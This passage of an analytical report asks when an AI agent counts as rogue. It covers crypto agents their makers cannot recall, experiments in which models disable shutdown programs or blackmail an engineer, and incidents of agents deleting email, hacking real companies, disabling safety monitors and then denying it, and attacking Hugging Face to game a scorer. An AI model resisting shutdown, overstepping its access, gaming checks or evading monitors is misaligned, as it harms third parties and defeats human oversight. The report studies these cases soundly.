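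Another of the review's proposals comes closer to requiring monitoring. It asked officials to consider a criminal offence for a company whose model does harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". A court might well count having somebody watch the agents as a reasonable step. The proposal is only an option for now, and Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken such a law.

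## No party able to recall it: agents built to run without their makers

Watching an agent does little good unless somebody can also stop it. OpenAI could have stopped its agent in the Medicare portal if anyone had noticed it. Some developers deliberately give up that power by building "self-sovereign" agents, which hold their own money, pay for the computers they run on and keep their passwords where even their makers cannot read them.

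*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) draws on interviews with thirteen people who had worked on such agents and on ten recorded talks by prominent people in the field. It puts the number of agents in the thousands and cites an estimate that the cryptocurrency tokens tied to them were worth $10 billion in December 2024. Speculators set that price, and it does not represent money the agents could spend. A forum post, *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, calls the business "commercializing rogue AI". The label is understandable, since an agent that nobody can recall seems to be out of control by design.

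### The powers a maker gives up

The travel agency can read its forty booking agents' records, change their instructions, use their accounts and switch them off. The maker of a self-sovereign agent tries to do without all four powers, but the power to switch the agent off is by far the hardest to give up.

Makers usually run such an agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The agent creates its passwords and the key to its cryptocurrency wallet there, so nobody else ever has them. The owner can still cut off the computer's power.

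One developer told Hu and colleagues that the people who built his agent had no access to its email or Twitter account, and that the agent registered and posted by itself. The makers of another agent, tee_hee_he, locked themselves out for a limited time. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) says the agent's credentials stayed in a sealed environment with a "timed-release recovery window", so no developer could act as the agent during the run.

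The interviewees' main reason for wanting agents that run without their makers was trust. Suppose a thousand people each put £100 into an agent that trades for them. The maker could disappear with the £100,000 if he held the key to the agent's wallet, but not if only the agent held it. Another interviewee liked the idea that an agent could go on carrying out a group's policy after the people who agreed on it have left. *The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and argues that agents which depend on human intermediaries "remain tools rather than participants".

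Other people worry about who can shut a model down. In June 2026, Anthropic complied with a US national-security order by disabling two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Blockchain Commons, which advocates "self-sovereign computing", took this as proof that a government can switch off a leading model for everyone overnight.

The argument about theft doesn't require an agent that nobody can stop. Investors need to know that nobody else can spend their money, and a maker who can switch the agent off but can't open its wallet can't steal it. Hu and colleagues object that a kill switch keeps a human in central control, which defeats the purpose. They have a point, since the maker could threaten to leave the £100,000 locked up for ever. But one of their interviewees suggested that a group could jointly hold the power to freeze an agent, which would make that threat harder to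 carry out.

### Who could stop a Spore.fun agent

Probably the best-documented agents of this kind belong to Spore.fun, an experiment launched in December 2024 by Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a company that runs sealed computing. Hu and Rong followed it for four months and interviewed two of its developers for *Spore in the Wild* (2025). Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and paid for its computing with the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 produced new agents with slightly altered settings. An agent whose token did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself. The original agent had thirteen descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

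Phala itself says the agents evolve "without human intervention", and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes them as running with "no human able to reach in and stop them". But Hu and Rong report that the developers had a kill switch that could end any agent "at will". A developer gave Hu and colleagues a narrower description, in which the server automatically stops running an agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. The two descriptions don't quite match, but in both the developers installed the switch.

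When people say that nobody can recall such an agent, they usually mean at most that its maker can't. Spore.fun's developers could still recall its agents, although they had given up reading the agents' keys and acting in their name. Many other parties could also intervene.

| Party | What it could do to a Spore.fun agent | Who else would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| The developers | Use the kill switch | People who hold the agent's token |
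| Phala, as host | Stop the server | Token holders, and perhaps other customers on the same server |
| A company serving the model | Probably nothing, since the model ran on Phala's network | Nobody |
| X | Suspend the account through which the agent finds buyers | The agent's followers |
| Trading venues | Refuse to trade the token that pays for its computing | Token holders |
| The operators of Solana, the blockchain it used | Pause the whole network | Everyone who uses Solana |
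| A court | Order any of the others to act | Depends on the order |

The developers could easily stop one agent, but Solana's operators could do so only by interrupting everyone else's business. X would only need to enforce its ordinary rule that accounts posting through its developer tools have a verified phone number. Hu and Rong call these powers "stacked veto points".

In 2016 an attacker was draining The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a partly fictional paper about agents that outlive their owners, that halting the program took a contested change to the whole network. Some users refused the change and kept running the old version.

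Newer projects seem to have similar points of control. In February 2026 Conway Research published the Automaton, whose description of itself as a "sovereign AI agent with write access to the real world" is quoted in COAI's *Position*. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) explains that it has to earn its running costs and stops when its wallet is empty. It needs no account or proof of identity to buy computing, but it buys from Conway's own cloud service, whose operator could presumably refuse to sell. It also pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose issuers tie their value to an ordinary currency, and Hu and Fangting list freezes by those issuers among the ways to contain an agent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the project anyway, because he thinks lengthening the feedback loop between humans and AI is a move in the wrong direction.

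In the same month, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 13, 2026* (2026), an agent paid for a second agent's server and model access without anyone approving the purchase. But the company that sold the model access confirmed the sale, so it knew about this customer and could have cut it off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that owning a wallet doesn't free an agent from human control, because operators can still shut down its model or its machines. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees expected most current agents to collapse if somebody cut off their data or their access to outside services.

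This might not hold for an agent that could move from host to host. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into four levels of independence. Whoever runs a level 1 agent can shut it down. A level 2 agent pays its own running costs but still depends on a particular host. A level 3 agent keeps running by copying itself to other hosts, and a level 4 agent also adapts to what people do against it.

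From level 3 onwards, recall depends on whether hosts can take copies down faster than the agent starts new ones. Suppose thirty copies are running. If hosts take down three a day while the agent starts two, all the copies will be gone in about a month. If the rates are reversed, there will be sixty by then.

Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, although they expected one in the near term. One obstacle was that agents struggled to earn enough to fund themselves. In a 2025 test they cite, leading agents completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance jobs, though newer models would probably do better. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a classification of agents that use blockchains, also lists self-funding agents in one of its least populated areas.

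### Tornado Cash: software that nobody can alter

Software that its makers cannot recall exists, but it is simpler than an AI agent. Tornado Cash, for example, mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot tell whose money comes out. Its core consists of smart contracts, programs that thousands of computers on a blockchain store and run. The people behind Tornado Cash permanently removed everyone's ability to change them. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said that an AI agent cannot run on a blockchain this way. It needs a particular machine, which somebody owns.

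The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash in 2022 for allegedly helping criminals, including North Koreans, launder money, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024). The sanctions prohibited Americans from dealing with the service but did not shut it down. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) adds that they also covered certain wallet addresses and the website's address. Six users sued, arguing that the law behind the sanctions reaches only "property" and that contracts nobody can alter are not property. They lost in the district court, but on 26 November 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

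The court held that property has to be something a person can own. According to 600 Camp's summary of the ruling, *What is “property”?* (2024), nobody can change or remove these contracts, so nobody, including their creators, owns or controls them. Nor can anyone stop other people from using them. The judges recognised that bad actors may take advantage of Tornado Cash, but did not think this widened the statute.

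The ruling probably doesn't help most makers of AI agents. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the court's reasoning would not seem to apply where an organisation keeps some control over its service, and Spore.fun's developers kept a kill switch. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees had already reasoned similarly about his own project. He thought his team remained legally responsible for its agent because they controlled whether it kept running, even though somebody else had launched the token tied to it.

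The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025. The next month a federal judge in Texas ruled that they had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but deadlocked on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. The contracts kept running throughout, and neither Storm nor the court could withdraw them.

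The Tornado Cash contracts have no goals, and they process a thief's deposit the same way as anyone else's. They nonetheless count as rogue under the recall criterion, which seems odd for programs that still do exactly what they did when first deployed.

An agent that nobody could recall would be more worrying than a smart contract that nobody could recall, because people can read a contract and work out in advance what it will do. Tomasz Stanczak, who founded the Ethereum software company Nethermind, said in one of the talks that Hu and colleagues analysed that code is strict, while agents built on language models hallucinate and make surprising decisions.

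Sealing an agent doesn't make it predictable. Two Spore.fun agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code, but after two weeks of different exchanges on X, Adam was posting that it wanted no human involvement in its descendants, while Eve welcomed it. Although the developers couldn't read an agent's keys, users could still influence what it did. They found that repeating an insult often enough would fill an agent's memory until the agent repeated it too.

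### Instances, access and models

Recalling an agent can mean stopping a running copy, withdrawing the agent's access, or taking back the model it runs on.

Stopping an instance is the simplest form of recall, and it is what Spore.fun's kill switch did, but the stop may not be permanent. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down irreversibly. Hu and Fangting add that an agent that stopped because its wallet was empty can resume if anyone refills the wallet, even decades later.

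Withdrawing access means cancelling the agent's passwords, freezing its money or blocking its use of a model. This can work even on copies that nobody has located, if they depend on that access. It can also disrupt many harmless agents. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it presumably stopped every agent that relied on them and had no substitute.

A developer can recall a model only while it controls the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers, including the makers of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, have published theirs. Anyone may then have a copy, so nobody can collect all the copies.

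The recall criterion doesn't require that anyone be able to withdraw the model, which seems right. Nobody can withdraw the model that the student's forgotten library agent runs on, but whoever finds the old machine can unplug it. If recall had to include the model, every agent running on published weights would be rogue from the start.

Published weights make recall harder because there is no longer a company serving the model that could step in. They also let someone whose agent has been stopped start another on the same model the next day.

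### Testing the criterion

Monitoring helps people notice an agent's harm sooner, and being able to recall the agent limits how long the harm continues after that. Suppose again that one of the travel agency's agents overcharges customers by £200 a day, but this time somebody notices on the first evening. If the agency can stop the agent at once, customers lose £200. If it takes ninety days to find a host willing to act, they lose £18,000, even though the agency has been watching the whole time.

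An agent can meet this criterion whether or not it does any harm. Even if nobody could have stopped Spore.fun's agents, they mostly posted jokes and advertised tokens, and the main victims would have been people who lost money on a gamble. By contrast, the companies behind the most alarming incidents of 2026 could stop their own agents. OpenAI contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face once it learned what they had done, but by then the break-in was over.

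The criterion also ignores whether the person who can shut the agent down wants to. The thieves don't intend to stop the stolen model, and MJ Rathbun's operator was slow to act. It mattered more to Shambaugh whether someone willing to stop the agent could do so.

Calling an agent "recallable" is not very informative without saying who could stop it, how quickly, and what else would be disrupted. "Phala can stop this agent within minutes without affecting its other customers" would be a useful claim, and Phala could check it. "Solana's operators could stop it by halting the network" may also be true, but they would not halt the network over a few rude posts.

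People often learn whether they can recall an agent only when they try. Hu and colleagues found that the builders they interviewed had not fully anticipated many of the problems they ran into. Ordinary developers may be in a similar position. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI has no single off switch, because companies can turn off individual servers but powerful systems run across many of them. OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests the incident exposed weaknesses in the old one.

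A deployer could find some of these weaknesses earlier by holding a drill in which it stops every copy it knows of, cancels the passwords and looks a day later for anything still running. The drill might turn up a forgotten instance or an account that nobody had closed. Passing it would be less reassuring if the agent resists being stopped, because the agent might behave differently when the order was real.

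## Resistance to shutdown: experiments on models told they will be switched off

Nearly all the evidence about whether agents resist being switched off comes from experiments.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, tested whether models resist shutdown in its 2025 paper *Shutdown resistance in large language models*. In the experiment, a model solves simple maths problems on a simulated computer and runs a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warns that the next fetch will start a program that shuts the computer down. The model can fetch the problem and let the shutdown happen, or it can interfere with the shutdown program and keep solving problems.

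In an early round, Palisade ran each model 100 times with a request to "please allow yourself to be shut down" and 100 times without it. With the request, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown 7 times and its Codex-mini 12 times, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models never did, according to Blaze Media's *OpenAI sabotaged commands to prevent itself from being shut off* (2025). Without it, Gemini interfered 9 times and Claude 3 times. OpenAI's o3 interfered 79 times without the request, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

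The full study covered thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls it the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when nobody had asked them to allow it. Asking them to allow it in the user's message cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 was much less predictable.

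| What the researchers told Grok 4 | Runs in which it interfered |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 92.6% |
| Allow shutdown (in the user's message) | 72% |
| Allow shutdown (in the system prompt) | 97% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interrupts the task | 67% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | 2% |

A system prompt holds the standing instructions that a model receives before any user writes to it, and models are supposed to give it more weight than a user's message. Moving the request there should have reduced interference, but the rate rose from 72 to 97 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is for one model under one condition.

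### Google DeepMind's reply

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind researchers who study why models behave as they do, suspected that the instructions were to blame. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the test and ran it 1,000 times per condition on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it fetched the next problem at once, so it failed if it first tried to save its answers. Palisade had counted only successful interference. This difference in counting probably explains much of the gap between Palisade's 9 per cent for Gemini and the 93 per cent non-compliance that the DeepMind researchers found.

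When researchers told Gemini in advance that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, it did so in 84 per cent of runs. In the other 16 per cent, its written reasoning always mentioned a need to finish the maths or avoid losing its progress. Compliance rose to 100 per cent when the researchers stated explicitly that allowing shutdown came before every other instruction and that the model should keep fetching problems. The same wording stopped all interference by o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs.

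Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the user had given the model two orders, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without indicating which mattered more. A reader objected that the original order wasn't very ambiguous, since someone told to take a maths quiz and to give up their pen to anyone who tried to take it wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers answered that an escape room was a better comparison. If a player finds the key to the next door and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early, the player might well assume that the announcement is part of the game. In 89 per cent of the runs in which Gemini disobeyed despite the advance warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

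Palisade could accept much of this. It described its experiment as testing whether models would resist being turned off "in order to continue pursuing their goals", which is close to what the DeepMind researchers found Gemini doing. The two groups still disagree about how far clear wording solves the problem. Palisade had also tried clearer wordings, but Grok 4 still interfered in 2 per cent of runs under the strongest. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's clarified wordings in their own set-up and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall, whose article appears in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, considers it an open question why some resistance survived.

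### What the experiments show about motive

A model that interferes with its shutdown may have mistaken the warning for part of a puzzle. It may be trying to finish its task, which it can't do once it is off. Or it may tend to keep itself running whatever its task is, which people call a survival drive. Palisade's main result doesn't distinguish between these explanations because all three predict interference.

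The tendency to resist shutdown, whatever it is, gives way to a clear order when the instructions put shutdown first. That rules out a drive strong enough to override instructions, but not a weaker one. The DeepMind researchers also told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and compliance stayed at 100 per cent. This was a less demanding test of a survival drive than it sounds, because they used the wording that had already produced perfect compliance. A mild preference for staying on would have been easier to see under the earlier wording, where Gemini obeyed 84 per cent of the time and the rate had room to fall.

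The best evidence against a survival drive seems to be another of the researchers' tests. They returned to the original instructions, which did not give shutdown priority, and gave the shutdown order after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A model that kept itself running for its own sake would have had as much reason to interfere after the last problem as before it.

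Observing no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the researchers expected that a large enough sample might include some failures. A model that treats the experiment as a test may also behave differently when the shutdown is real.

Anthropic's best-known experiment is harder to explain as a model trying to finish a task. Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails that implied a plan to replace it, and others suggesting that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to News Ghana, it threatened to expose him in about 84 per cent of runs. The model was trying to prevent a shutdown that nobody had yet ordered. However, the scenario was as artificial as the maths test and left the model few other ways to object.

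Commenters under the DeepMind post disagreed partly about whether the motive matters. One argued that staying on helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to avoid shutdown without any special drive to survive. (Marshall's example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charger when its battery runs low, though nobody thinks it wants to live.) Another replied that a model that resists because of the task it has just received is very different from one with a lasting goal of its own. If the task is the cause, a deployer can write that shutdown takes precedence and expect the model to obey. The first commenter doubted that this would last, because people would have to think of every unwanted shortcut and forbid each one, and every new instance could work out for itself that staying on was useful. Their main disagreement is whether people will be able to control increasingly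 capable agents by telling them in plain language what takes priority.

The motive matters less for deciding whether an agent is rogue, because an agent that disables its off switch has resisted shutdown even if it did so to finish a maths quiz. Knowing the motive helps in choosing a remedy. Clearer wording may be enough if the agent misunderstood its instructions, but it won't be if the agent understood them.

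Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from these experiments. Palisade used a single task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and most of the thirteen models showed little resistance to shutdown once the instructions were clear. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". That rating means some evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, not that the danger is unlikely. None of the studies did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

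### Results on the models of 2026

Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety organisation, repeated the maths test in October 2026 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania*, the model disabled the shutdown program in 39 per cent of runs when it received only the warning, and in 2.56 per cent when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Palisade found a similar pattern in 2025.

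In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used a setting closer to ordinary work. They took records of agents partway through coding tasks, inserted an order to stop, and recorded what the model did next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (faults to fix in existing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real conversations between developers and coding agents). With seven models, six wordings of the order and ten interruption points, this came to 63,000 tests.

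The shutdown order might have come from an impostor, so the researchers gave each model a way to check the order's signature. The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, or about 2 per cent overall. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, the smallest model that the paper names by size, had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were at most 0.3 per cent on all three.

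The published percentages imply that in roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, a model checked the order, learned that it was genuine and still didn't stop. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of the models that failed to stop issued their next command without refusing or asking for more time. Monitoring only for open refusals would have missed them. Some stated reasons were fairly ordinary. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because the budget was nearly spent, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

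When the researchers removed the signature check, Fable 5's rate rose from 0 to 23 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and Qwen's from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent. A model may have good reason to doubt an unsigned message that tells it to drop its work, so these higher rates reflect both caution and disobedience.

The tests also had no real off switch for the models to interfere with. The researchers blocked every command a model proposed, so they could observe only whether it would have kept working. Almost a fifth of the failures on SWE-chat came from models that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. The 2 per cent therefore measures disobedience, whereas Palisade and Fangcun AI measured interference with the shutdown itself. A model could score low on one measure and high on the other.

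Current models usually stop when someone they can identify clearly orders them to, but some disable a shutdown program when they are only told that it is about to run. The published tests don't show how often either happens in real use.

### A deleted inbox and three real companies

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, gave the best-known account of an agent that would not stop. In February 2026 she connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real one it deleted more than 200 messages. Yue wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb".

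According to *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026), the cause was compaction. When an agent's record of its work grows too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary. The real inbox was much larger than the test one, and the summary left out Yue's instruction to wait.

The incident trackers described this as disobedience. An AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) attributes the deletions to the agent "ignoring a critical safety rule". But the agent could not have ignored the rule if the summary had dropped it. The AI Incident Database emphasizes the stop commands that Yue sent while the agent was deleting, and compaction doesn't explain why those failed. The software may have held her messages back until the agent finished what it was doing,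 or the model may have received them and carried on. Either way, Yue did stop the agent at the computer, and there is no sign that it interfered.

In the other event, an agent stopped without being told to. In May 2026 the security firm Irregular was testing Google's Gemini on a task involving a fictional company. A misconfiguration gave the test environment internet access it should not have had, Moon (2026) reported in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had believed their websites were part of its test, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said Gemini stopped in each case once it realised the companies were real, according to Eastern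 Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*.

This is Google's own account, and nobody has publicly identified the three companies. ETV Bharat contrasts Gemini with Anthropic's Claude, which carried on in a similar test after realising that it was accessing real companies. The contrast is evidence about the limits each model keeps to, but it reveals little about shutdown, because neither model is reported to have been told to stop. Google did not regard Gemini's conduct as misalignment, and Gemini has no result under the shutdown criterion.

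### Three ways a stop order can fail

Suppose an employee of the travel agency sends one of its booking agents the message "stop", and the agent keeps booking flights. The agent may not have registered the order because the message is waiting in a queue that it never reads. It may have read the message and ignored it. Or it may have acted against the order by altering the program that the employee uses to switch it off.

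The customers are equally annoyed in all three cases, but each needs a different response from the agency. If a message got stuck in a queue, the agency needs better software, and the model may not be at fault. If the agent ignores messages, the employee needs a way to stop it without its cooperation, such as cutting the power or cancelling its passwords. If the agent has altered its own off switch, it might alter the next one too, so the agency would have to put the switch out of its reach and find out what else it had altered.

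An agent resists shutdown only if it acts against the order, rather than merely ignoring it. Yue's agent either did not register her messages or ignored them, and her account gives no sign that it resisted. The agents that kept working in the ShutdownMod tests mostly ignored the order. An agent that replies that it would rather finish first is not resisting either, since the employee can still switch it off. Palisade's models did resist when they disabled the shutdown program. The DeepMind researchers counted some behavior as non-compliance that was not resistance, such as trying to hand in answers early.

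People tend to say an agent "refused to shut down" whether it ignored the order or acted against it. Counting both would produce more false alarms, as the first section's made-up population of 1,010 agents illustrates. Suppose somebody orders every agent to stop, and two of the ten dangerous agents and one of the harmless ones act against the order. Two of the three flags would be correct, compared with one in 71 when agents were flagged for a lack of monitoring. But if ignoring the order also counted, and harmless agents did so about as often as the models in the ShutdownMod tests, there would be around 20 false alarms and only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

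### How well resistance tracks danger

An agent that disables its off switch during real work is alarming, whatever its task. It has shown that it can make itself harder to stop, and a harmless agent would have few reasons to do that. If such resistance were easy to observe, it would probably be the most informative of the criteria discussed so far.

Resistance to shutdown is hard to use as a criterion because it appears only when somebody tries to stop the agent. MJ Rathbun ran for six days after attacking Shambaugh, and its operator does not seem to have tried to switch it off in that time. OpenAI's agent had finished with the Medicare portal weeks before anyone at the company knew. It is unclear whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face resisted containment. We know very little about how these agents would have responded to an order to stop.

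A deployer can test its agents by ordering them to stop. Biyani and colleagues' method makes this fairly easy, because it can insert an order into any recorded session, so nobody has to design a new task. But the result depends heavily on how the order is worded. Grok 4 would look hopeless or nearly safe depending on the wording the tester picked, and Fable 5 went from always obeying to disobeying 23 per cent of the time when the signature check was removed. One test with one wording is therefore weak evidence. A deployer would do better to use the wordings its staff would send at a bad moment, which probably wouldn't include a careful statement of priorities.

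An agent can also be too willing to shut down. Biyani and colleagues hid a shutdown order in files and query results that the agents read while working. The agents couldn't check who had written it, and the right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen, the model that most often disobeyed genuine orders, never stopped. If a hotel could switch off the travel agency's agents by writing "stop now" in a room description, the agency would want less obedient agents. The signature check is meant to let an agent obey its deployer's shutdown orders and ignore other people's.

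The criterion also misses any dangerous agent that doesn't need to resist, such as the thieves' stolen model or an agent that finishes before anyone orders it to stop. Biyani and colleagues concede that their tests would score an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down, a behaviour the researchers call "peer preservation". If one booking agent hid another's mistakes so that the agency would keep the other running, neither would have resisted its own shutdown, but the agency would have lost some control over which agents to keep.

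Interfering with monitoring may do more to keep an agent running than interfering with the off switch, because a person who never sees an alert has no reason to shut the agent down. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had disabled or weakened systems meant to detect misbehaviour, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. One of them then denied it to the programmer. OpenAI did not know whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. Neither is reported to have resisted shutdown, so neither counts as rogue by this criterion.

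## Goal divergence: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had a known owner, OpenAI, which could stop them once it knew what they were doing. People called them rogue mainly because of what they were trying to do. OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company, but they did it to try to pass a test that OpenAI had set, so it is hard to say where their goals diverged from OpenAI's.

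Two first-hand accounts came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period the researchers could examine, which ended on 13 July.

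### The test and the break-in

ExploitGym is a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability and asks it to exploit the vulnerability to get a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at hacking, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Some of the tasks were impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited with the specified vulnerability, and OpenAI counted 198 tasks that no model had solved.

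From 7 July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another on an improvised board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

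About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. METR found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

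The attack had mostly died down before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR rated as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process ended them but doesn't know which.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the company's research systems, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. Willison (2026),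 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests that day. Its responders shut down six processes and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and closed 311 of the stores the agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but they then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. Recalling the model therefore took at least nine days, even though OpenAI controlled every copy.

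OpenAI's account of the containment mentions no agent that tried to prevent it. METR couldn't check this, because its review stopped a week earlier, but it did see how a few agents reacted when Hugging Face locked them out, and none of those reactions amounts to resisting shutdown. One agent considered getting a new credential but decided to wait, another guessed that the service was overloaded, and a third told the others that its access had stopped working.

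The agents were much less accepting of other restrictions. On 5 July, after agents in an earlier run had taken control of a shared server, OpenAI took the server offline and then replaced it, which erased the message board the agents were using. By 8 July, new agents had set up another board and regained internet access.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the specified vulnerability. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer (the program that marks each attempt) would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

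Some agents tried to replace the target software with a version they could beat, and others tried to alter the records of their own work or interfere with the scoring. The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs stored there would reveal how the scorer worked. Some also thought, apparently without good reason, that part of the scorer might be running on Hugging Face's machines.

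METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or for other agents' records, 66 were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. An agent could have several motives. METR classified the main one as the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and as solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

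OpenAI instead says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", which is also how the press first reported the incident. The two accounts are similar, since a single file could hold both a solution and clues about the marking, and METR concedes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Still, the two organisations read records of the same incident and described the agents' goals differently.

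The agents knew the attack was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one wrote. Another reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." A few held back, including one that decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email a real researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, but none of them did.

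### Instructions, intentions and approval

Whether the agents' goals diverged from OpenAI's depends on what we take OpenAI's goal to have been.

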